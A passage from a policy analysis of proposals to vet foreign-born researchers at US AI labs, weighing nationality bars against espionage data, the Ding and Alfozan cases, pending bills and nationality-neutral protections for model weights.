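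The **Indian H-1B holder** is eligible under every rule except the bar on foreign persons and the citizens-only rule, but could suffer the most from exclusion. If the lab had no other work to offer, the engineer would lose the job on which the visa depends. H-1B workers who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, and Rahman reports that the Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period. A green card would end the engineer's dependence on the visa, but getting one may be outside the engineer's control. The administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, which many employment-based green cards require.

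So the three can't be ranked from most to least trusted. Each would fail a rule that at least one of the others passes, even though no one's work or conduct changes from one rule to the next.

### Why the counts differ so much

The rules exclude from 0 to 45 percent of the lab's researchers, mainly because they were written to solve different problems. TSA wanted to be able to get port cards back. The select agent law targets a few governments that support terrorism, while export controls can cover visa holders from friendly countries as well as hostile ones.

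The treatment of green-card holders makes the largest difference. A citizens-only rule excludes 200 more people than a bar on foreign persons. Removing the green-card exemption from a bar on Chinese citizens increases the number excluded by 70, almost six times the total excluded under the select agent rule.

The results also depend on how long a lab's foreign-born staff have been in the country. If all 400 of the invented lab's citizens by birth were born in the United States, 60 percent of its researchers are foreign-born. A second invented lab has the same foreign-born share, but its foreign-born staff have been in the country longer, with 400 naturalized citizens, 150 green-card holders and only 50 visa holders.

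| Rule | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on all foreign persons | 250 excluded | 50 excluded |
| Citizens only | 450 excluded | 200 excluded |

The two labs would look identical in a study of birthplaces. Real labs could resemble either one, so the 70 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many researchers the United States would lose from sensitive work.

Immigration policy can also change the mix while the vetting rules stay the same. If 100 of the first lab's visa holders received green cards, a bar on foreign persons would exclude 150 people instead of 250, while a citizens-only rule would still exclude 450. Higher visa costs could gradually reduce the number of visa holders by discouraging new hires. In September 2025, the administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions, and it has since proposed a separate fee of $103,265. *Trump's immigration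 policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that courts were still blocking the first fee in late October 2026.

A rule could restrict only access to the model weights, rather than apply to all 1,000 researchers. Suppose 80 people at the first lab can copy the weights, and they have the same mix of statuses as everyone else. A bar on foreign persons would then remove 20 of them, and a citizens-only rule would remove 36. Researchers barred from the weights could keep working on projects that don't require them.

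If the lab had recruited most of its specialists in training large models from abroad, though, 50 of those 80 people might be visa holders. Losing them could stop a training run, even though they are only 5 percent of the research staff.

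## Whether nationality predicts theft or spying

A bar on all Chinese citizens would exclude 160 of the 1,000 researchers at the first hypothetical lab. Some of the data support the view of the bar's supporters that Chinese citizenship is a warning sign, but even a real warning sign can be nearly useless for identifying thieves if thieves are rare enough.

### The argument from coercion

In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese researchers at American labs have "little choice but to comply" with Chinese intelligence services. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and Mahmood said that Chinese spies put immense pressure on nationals who do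 research abroad.

China can't easily enforce Article 7 against someone in San Francisco, but relatives in China give it leverage. Officials could threaten a researcher's parents, or stop the researcher from leaving after a visit. Someone honest, solvent and happy at work might still give in, and a background check might find nothing worrying about them. Citizenship is much easier to check than vulnerability to this kind of pressure, which makes it a tempting substitute.

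Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone can be threatened through family, though. China doesn't recognize dual nationality, so Article 7 stops applying to a researcher who becomes a US citizen, but the researcher's parents in Chengdu are no safer. A Chinese visa holder whose whole family has moved to California may be harder to threaten than an American-born engineer with Chinese in-laws. If family is the problem, investigators need to ask both citizens and non-citizens about their relatives. The argument also doesn't justify exempting green-card holders.

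Mahmood didn't estimate how often Chinese researchers give in. Article 7 applies to more than a billion people, so a lab can't use it to work out which employees would steal.

Foreign agents also recruit people they have no power to coerce. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) describes a German case in which prosecutors allege that a married couple cultivated professors in AI and aerospace and drew some of them to China to give paid "civilian" lectures to audiences that were actually from state arms companies. Taiwan says Chinese operatives search social media for indebted soldiers, offer them loans, and then press them for secrets.

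### Why American citizens spy

The Defense Department has studied spying by US citizens for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) analyzes 209 citizens who spied or tried to. The cases come from press reports, biographies and other public sources. The 209 include some people who defected, died or made a plea deal before a court could convict them of espionage.

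Sixty-seven of the 209 began in 1990 or later. Money was a motive for 28 percent of this group, down from 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came next at 22 percent, followed by disgruntlement and a wish to please someone.

Sixty percent of the group volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. So threats from a foreign government can't explain most of these cases. But American citizens are less likely than Chinese visa holders to have parents living under a hostile government, so coercion might matter more among people the study leaves out.

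The study includes no non-citizens, so it can't show whether they spy more often than citizens, but it does show that a citizenship rule lets some spies through. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a military contractor in Hawaii, had a Top Secret clearance. He began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defense. His lawyer said he acted out of love, but he pleaded guilty and got more than seven years in prison.

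Herbig also found that 62 of the 209 had no clearance when they started spying. About a third of those 62 relied on an accomplice with access to classified information. Similarly, a researcher barred from a lab's model weights might get them through a colleague who has access.

### Offenders by birthplace

The best public data for comparing immigrants with people born in the United States come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favors immigration. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 people identified as having committed espionage or related crimes on US soil from 1990 to 2019. The count covers theft from companies as well as from the government, and includes people who were convicted, fled, or were still awaiting trial.

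More than half of the 1,485 people (815) had violated the Arms Export Control Act, often by smuggling guns. Of these, 281 had supplied buyers in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Nowrasteh therefore also calculated the figures without arms-export cases, and those figures are more relevant to an AI lab.

| Birthplace | All offenders | Annual chance | Offenders without arms-export cases | Annual chance |
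|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| India | 26 | 1 in 2.7 million | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |

People born in China were 16 times as likely as the average person in the study to become identified offenders. They were 32 times as likely as people born in the United States, or 42 times as likely if the arms cases are excluded. Even if the data exaggerate the difference several times over, birthplace still predicts risk somewhat.

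A country list would not necessarily track hostile governments. Taiwan, a close US partner, had about the same rate as Russia. And of the 276 offenders whose crimes benefited China, only 171 were born there, while 65 were born in the United States.

Ancestry, unlike birthplace, did not predict offending. US-born Americans of Chinese descent made up about 1.1 percent of the US population and 0.9 percent of the US-born offenders. These figures give a lab no reason to treat every employee with a Chinese name as a higher risk, and doing so would be illegal.

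Nowrasteh gives several reasons for caution. The annual rates for immigrants count visitors as well as residents, so they probably understate the risk among people who live and work in the country. The study also omits spies who were never caught, and professionals are presumably better at avoiding capture than amateurs.

Other problems could make Chinese immigrants seem more likely to spy than they are. Investigators find more spies in the groups they scrutinize more closely, and prosecutors may quietly expel or ignore spies from friendly countries. The study found 17 China-born offenders from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. More spying, closer scrutiny and a growing immigrant population could all have contributed to that rise.

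Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an analysis of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found that as many as one in five Asian Americans accused of spying may be innocent, compared with 11 percent of defendants with Western names. Kim doesn't treat this as proof of bias, because some people who escape conviction are guilty, and part of the disparity in charges could reflect a real difference in who commits the crime.

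Neither Nowrasteh nor Herbig compares the risks posed by visa holders, green-card holders and naturalized citizens. Nowrasteh traced the original visas of some people charged under the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2018, and found that about half of them had first come as students. But a former student may have become a citizen years before committing a crime. So we can't tell from these data whether exempting green-card holders lets in more thieves or only keeps more innocent researchers.

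### How many innocent people a bar excludes

Suppose each of the invented lab's 160 Chinese citizens had the annual risk that Nowrasteh found for people born in China, 1 in 403,589. The lab could then expect one offender among them about every 2,500 years.

That is surely too optimistic, because the published rate covers tourists, retirees and restaurant workers, most of whom have no access to anything worth stealing. Suppose the authorities catch only one offender in ten, counting visitors cuts the apparent risk in half, and an AI researcher is five times as likely to steal secrets as the average person in the data. The true risk would then be 100 times the published rate. All three numbers are guesses, so the table gives a wide range. Its last column assumes the bar keeps each person out for ten years.

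| Risk compared with the published rate | Annual chance per person | Offenders among the lab's 160 Chinese citizens | Innocent people excluded per offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 in 404,000 | One every 2,500 years | About 40,000 |
| 10 times | 1 in 40,000 | One every 250 years | About 4,000 |
| 100 times | 1 in 4,000 | One every 25 years | About 400 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 400 | One every 2.5 years | About 40 |

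Even in the last row, about 39 of every 40 people excluded would never have stolen anything. The risk among native-born Americans is so low that a group with 32 times that risk can still have a very low one. The ratio between the two groups is therefore a poor basis for a bar. The absolute risk among the people it would exclude matters more, and nobody has published a good estimate of that for AI researchers.

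The calculation is based on the number of people, not on how much damage each theft does. If one theft gave a hostile military a copy of the best American model, some officials might think it worth excluding 400 innocent researchers to prevent it. But excluding them would have to prevent the theft, and a foreign service that lost its Chinese recruit might approach an indebted American at the same lab or hack in from outside. The lab would also lose the work of all 400 researchers, and some of them might take their skills to a Chinese competitor.

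Looking at immigration as a whole, Nowrasteh similarly concluded that the danger justified excluding individuals who posed a threat, but not banning travel and immigration from China. The 2021 study covers a period before frontier AI labs existed in their current form, so it can't establish how much damage a theft from one would do.

### Linwei Ding

The best-known AI case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, when a Chinese technology startup was recruiting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google's data centers use to train large AI models.

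In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Mahmood relied heavily on this verdict in testimony three months later, presenting Ding as someone Chinese intelligence had prompted to act. But in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government.

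Ding's trade-secret convictions stand, though he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The thefts are described as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The US government has since sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to Ding, and Beijing has objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

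The courts have established that Ding, a Chinese citizen, stole AI secrets, but not that Beijing forced or directed him to. A bar on all Chinese citizens would have kept him out, but one that exempted green-card holders would have done so only if he was on a visa. The reports on the case don't include his immigration status.

An investigation when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, because the thefts, according to prosecutors, began three years later. Google would have had a better chance of catching him by watching for unusual copying and regularly asking employees about outside business interests. Those checks would work equally well on an American planning to start a rival company.

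### The OpenAI engineer

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Justice Department's announcement, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that Alfozan put it there.

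Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and Chhabria has set the trial for January 20, 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). As of November 18, he faced no espionage charge. In October, the government hadn't said whether it believed he was working alone or for a foreign state, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

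Prosecutors have nevertheless stressed Alfozan's Saudi ties. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a court filing that alleges he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan allegedly replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested. When the FBI arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for parental leave. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

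Alfozan left custody in November on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors want him back in jail because they think he might flee, and that a hearing on their request was scheduled for December 3. His lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

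The Washington Post reported on October 15 that Alfozan holds a green card. If so, he could have met the immigration rules of all four existing programs. The invented lab's broader rules would have treated him and Ding as follows.

| Rule | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on Chinese citizens, with a green-card exemption | Excluded only if on a visa | Allowed |
| Bar on all Chinese citizens | Excluded | Allowed |
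| Bar on all foreign persons | Excluded only if on a visa | Allowed |
| Citizens only | Excluded | Excluded |

The citizens-only rule is the only one certain to exclude both men, but at the invented lab it would exclude 450 of the 1,000 researchers. It also wouldn't stop a native-born or naturalized American from doing what prosecutors say Alfozan did.

A country list would also miss thieves from friendly countries. In 2026, a US court sentenced an Israeli citizen working in Arizona to time served for conspiring to steal semiconductor design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. A list written to prevent AI espionage probably wouldn't include Israel.

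If Alfozan had answered truthfully, an investigator who asked him about foreign contacts might have learned of the alleged messages. But foreign governments and companies try to hire many AI researchers, and an offer to work abroad isn't evidence of spying. Restricting access to the weights wouldn't have helped either, because the alleged target was executives' conversations in a meeting room. Alfozan already wasn't authorized to attend those meetings. OpenAI estimates that the recorder had been in place for about two days when its staff found it.

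## Proposals for vetting foreign staff at AI labs

Congress hasn't created a vetting program for AI labs, and most proposals from 2025 and 2026 borrow from existing programs. A group of senators wants to bar certain nationalities, as the select agent program does, but with China included. Just Security favors individual investigations like the nuclear industry's. Other proposals would protect model weights without considering workers' nationality, or make it easier for foreign researchers to settle in the United States.

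### A bar on Chinese nationals

The most developed proposal for a nationality bar would cover the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, not private companies. On January 13, 2026, 11 Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to deny Chinese nationals access to all of the laboratories' sites, information and technology (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, President Trump's program to use the laboratories' expertise to win the AI race with China.

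In the 2025 defense act, Congress had already limited foreign access to the nuclear-weapons laboratories, which Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* lists as Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The senators wanted a rule for all 17 national laboratories.

They wrote that the department approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024. That figure leaves out green-card holders, so they estimated that hundreds or even thousands more Chinese citizens worked at the laboratories. Cotton and Sen. Mike Lee gave newer figures in a June letter (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026).

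| Fiscal year | Who the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese and Russian citizens with access | More than 8,000 |
| 2024 | Chinese nationals approved for access, without green-card holders | About 3,200 |
| 2025 | Chinese nationals on short visits | About 1,900 |
| 2025 | Chinese nationals on long research assignments | About 1,300 |
| 2025 | Chinese nationals employed at the laboratories | About 2,100 |

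The 2023 figure comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee. The rows count different things, so they don't form a trend. Visits and assignments in 2025 totaled 3,200, the same as the previous year's approvals, which fits the two senators' complaint that the department hadn't substantially reduced access. The 2,100 employees may include many of the green-card holders missing from the 2024 figure, but the senators didn't give the employees' immigration status.

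In their January letter, the senators argued that vetting couldn't replace a bar. They said the department's counterintelligence office can't keep up with the number of Chinese nationals. That is a reason to hire more investigators or approve fewer visitors, but not to bar everyone. They also said that China hides researchers' ties to the Communist Party and can compel even people without such ties. These points are harder to answer, because a larger counterintelligence office could still miss a hidden tie or a future threat. But they apply almost as well to naturalized citizens, whom the bar would not cover. The senators also predicted that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", without citing a case in which a laboratory scientist had done so.

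Their restrictions would probably be stricter than the select agent program's. They criticized the 3,200 figure for omitting green-card holders, which suggests they would exclude green-card holders too, and they proposed no waivers.

Cotton and Lee had introduced a more flexible version, the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, in March 2025. Rep. Pat Harrigan leads the House version, described in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). It would bar nationals of China, Russia and the three current state sponsors of terrorism (Iran, North Korea and Cuba).

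The energy secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's counterintelligence director, if the benefits of giving someone access outweighed the security and economic risks. The government would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The waivers make the bill closer to Berkeley Lab's existing rule than to the select agent bar. At Berkeley Lab, a senior official can approve citizens of listed countries. Paul Dabbar, a former undersecretary of energy, recommended a similar default ban with waivers at a Senate hearing, according to the South China Morning Post.

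A waiver only helps people if officials have time to review their applications. If thousands of Chinese researchers applied, many of the cases would go to the counterintelligence office that the senators described as overwhelmed.

In June 2026, the bill's sponsors said Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). Two months later, the Free Beacon still expected the bill to receive broad bipartisan support.

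A ban at the national laboratories could also affect private companies. OpenAI has run one of its models on the laboratories' supercomputers. Under the senators' wording, a Chinese engineer at the company couldn't work on such a project if it involved laboratory information or technology, even from an office in San Francisco.

### Checks that deepen with access

A July 2026 Just Security article proposed vetting employees according to the harm they could do. The US government already does this for its own jobs, with deeper investigations for more sensitive positions.

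| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of government lists |
| Use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous hacking or weapons abilities | A review of substantive contacts abroad, as under the arms-export rules |
| Copy model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and an assessment of foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability |

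The factors in the last row come from SEAD-4, the guidelines that federal officials use to decide who can hold a security clearance. The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, which has drafted a security standard for AI labs, also proposes vetting, monitoring and access controls that become stricter in stages.

The closest precedents are the nuclear rule's extra interview for people who control a plant's computer networks and the select agent program's suitability checks for work with the most dangerous agents.

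The main advantage is that a lab would need to investigate only a few people in depth. At the hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 80 people could copy the weights. The lab could also ask an American-born engineer with gambling debts and a Chinese engineer with parents in Chengdu the same questions, and judge each on their answers.

The middle group is the hardest to handle. According to Just Security, most employees would need only the basic check, but many researchers at a leading lab probably use unreleased models every week, so the contacts review could cover much of the research staff. If the lab also copied the arms-export presumption about contacts in China, it would flag most researchers who grew up there, which could closely resemble a nationality bar.

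Labs would also have to know exactly what each worker can access. An engineer who maintains the training software might be able to copy the model weights without having formal permission to open them. A lab that based its vetting on job titles would not vet that engineer thoroughly enough.

Vetting wouldn't remove the need for export licenses either. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. A Chinese researcher who passed the most thorough check might still have to wait for a license before working with controlled technology.

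### Federal help under NSPM-11

A lab can't search classified intelligence files, so its investigators could miss something the government knows. President Trump offered some help on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a week before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic.

The president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centers. Labs therefore don't have to take part, and a partnership doesn't have to include vetting. The memorandum sets no rule for any nationality or immigration status.

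The 120 days ended on October 3, and no agency appears to have announced by then that it was vetting lab employees. Some of the work may be secret, because intelligence agencies are involved and the president ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about someone's access. This would reduce the conflict with California's law on background reports, because the lab wouldn't hold a report for the applicant to request. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

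The arrangement would resemble the FBI's role in the select agent program, but without that program's notice of refusal and right to appeal. NSPM-11 sets no standard for a recommendation and expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. An engineer might never find out why the lab withdrew its offer. Because the partnership is voluntary, following a recommendation wouldn't protect the lab from a discrimination suit.

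Voluntary programs can become hard to refuse when the government is also a customer. In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) asks whether joining a planned reserve of private AI experts could become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon. Voluntary vetting could become a similar condition.

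### Security measures that ignore nationality

A lab can make theft harder without deciding whom to trust. It can limit how many people can copy the weights, require a second person to approve large transfers, and investigate unusual downloads. These controls work the same way against a Chinese visa holder, an American with debts, and an outsider using a stolen password.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, have proposed federal guidance of this kind. Their Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act would direct the NSA to identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and advise on preventing theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The advice would cover insider threats, network access, counterintelligence and the protection of model weights, PYMNTS reports.

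The labs have already started. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes a Financial Times investigation of their security:

- **OpenAI** has hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. It keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. A former FBI agent runs its corporate security.
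- **Anthropic** has hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. It told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.
- **Meta** keeps its superintelligence lab in a building that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

None of the three has published its vetting criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether nationality affects who gets access.

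*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. A smaller lab might not be able to afford such a team, which is one argument for having the government do some of the work.

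Some threats have little to do with immigration status. In its securities filing, Anthropic said people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. A visa rule wouldn't stop an applicant who claims to be an American citizen and has convincing documents. The nuclear rule is the better precedent because it requires operators to verify each applicant's true identity.

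The Nvidia scandal involved someone whom no hiring rule would have screened out. In November 2026, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at another company, and lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive over it. US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited her, while China denies any espionage. Nvidia's board doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets. Jensen Huang held a security clearance, so he had already passed a more demanding check than any of the four infrastructure programs requires. A former FBI counterintelligence operative told Fortune that companies should teach executives to recognize manipulation and give colleagues a way to intervene when a boss won't listen.

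Universal controls are weakest against people who need model weights for their work and behave normally until they steal them. The controls also depend on the security team applying them evenly, because examining Chinese employees' downloads more closely than everyone else's would turn a neutral policy into national-origin discrimination.

### Easier immigration for key researchers

Any rule based on immigration status would exclude fewer people if foreign researchers could get green cards or citizenship sooner. This could matter a great deal to OpenAI. Katrina Mulligan, its director of national security partnerships, told a conference that "roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons", according to ClearanceJobs.

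Export law counts green-card holders as US persons. If Mulligan used the term in that sense, an order like the one Anthropic received could have cut off half of OpenAI's researchers, twice the share at the hypothetical lab. If she meant only citizens, the order would have affected fewer people, because some of that half would have green cards.

IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) makes 11 recommendations for attracting and keeping foreign AI researchers, including a simpler immigration process. The think tank argues that growing waits make it harder for the United States to keep these researchers. A green card would satisfy export law and the select agent rule, but a citizens-only rule would also require faster naturalization. The immigration service refused to speed up naturalization for airport screeners.

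Changing someone's immigration status doesn't change the risk they pose. A researcher who got a green card in six months instead of six years would have the same relatives abroad and a shorter American record for investigators to check. Fast-tracking researchers would therefore weaken the case for exempting green-card holders. Congress could deal with this by offering faster green cards only to researchers who agree to a full investigation.

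### Bills on AI safety

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills are mainly about what a model can do, and much less about who works on it.

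The July 2026 draft of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to explain how they use cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, but that clause doesn't mention nationality or background checks. The draft would also have a new undersecretary for AI security set minimum requirements for developers' plans, and the undersecretary might decide that protecting weights includes vetting the people who can access them. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

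If the undersecretary went further and required citizenship, the rule could face the same challenge as the Civil Service Commission's ban in *Hampton*.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

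The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external auditors of model safety. This could create a new vetting problem, because the auditors may need access to unreleased models or confidential security plans. A lab that carefully investigates its own engineers could still be exposed through an auditor's staff.

### Whether researchers would leave

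Opponents of a nationality bar warn that it would drive talented people to China. Just Security notes that Beijing recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming and has approached leading scientists with no ties to China. It has also introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

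The United States still attracts many more people than China does. The Straits Times reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had "made the opposite journey". The article is about China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners, so the ratio probably compares Chinese researchers in America with foreign researchers in China, rather than with Chinese researchers who returned home.

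The study of 100 China-educated researchers is better evidence about who stays. Six years later, 13 of them were no longer at US institutions, though some may not have moved to China. That is about two departures a year. If a new bar made ten of the 100 leave at once, the loss would equal almost five years of departures at that rate.

Nobody knows how many would leave. The researchers in that study could work at nearly any American company, and most had probably planned their careers on that basis. Green-card holders shut out of model training could change jobs without leaving the country. Visa holders might have to leave, but not necessarily for China, since Britain and Canada also have AI companies.

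The GATE Act could provide better evidence if it passed. Researchers could track where the thousands of Chinese nationals who now visit or work at the national laboratories went next. But the results might not apply to private labs, because a national laboratory scientist has different reasons to stay than an engineer with large stock holdings.

### What a vetting statute would have to decide

Congress would first have to decide which **immigration status** to require. It could accept anyone with permission to work, as nuclear plants do, or require a green card or citizenship. If half of OpenAI's researchers really are foreign persons, requiring a green card would disrupt the company immediately. Accepting anyone with permission to work would avoid that, but then only a serious individual investigation could keep a foreign agent with a valid visa from reaching the model weights.

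A law that singled out nationalities would need a list of countries and someone to edit it. The existing list of state sponsors of terrorism omits China and changes for diplomatic reasons. The GATE Act names its countries in the text, so only Congress could remove one. An agency that controlled the list could respond faster to a new threat, but researchers could lose access just as suddenly.

The number of people who need vetting depends on which **assets the law protects**. A law that covered only the weights might apply to a few dozen engineers at each lab. If it also covered training code, unreleased models and research plans, it would apply to most researchers. Even the broader version would not cover executives' conversations, which were allegedly the target at OpenAI. Legislators would also have to decide whether the law covers contractors, cloud providers and the new safety auditors.

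Either the lab or a federal office could decide whom to clear. A lab knows its own systems and can act quickly, but it may go easy on a star researcher or turn down anyone who looks risky to avoid bad publicity. A federal office would be more consistent across companies and could search classified files, but it would need enough investigators, and the labs are now hiring many of the people with the right experience.

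An **appeal** must be quick to help a visa holder. TSA's 60-day target for waiver decisions is as long as the current grace period for a fired H-1B worker, so an engineer could win an appeal after leaving the country. Congress could prevent this by requiring the lab to keep the engineer in a paid job doing unrestricted work until the appeal ends. Congress would also have to decide how much secret evidence the engineer can see.

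How to treat **current staff** may be the hardest question. The GATE Act would cancel existing approvals, and the 2001 airport law gave TSA one year to replace the old screening workforce. A training course can prepare a replacement screener, but a researcher dismissed after four years of developing a lab's training methods leaves with that knowledge and perhaps a grievance, and a competitor could hire them. But a law that applied only to new hires would leave the people who know the most unvetted. Congress could let current employees keep their access while investigators vetted them, starting with those who can copy the model weights.
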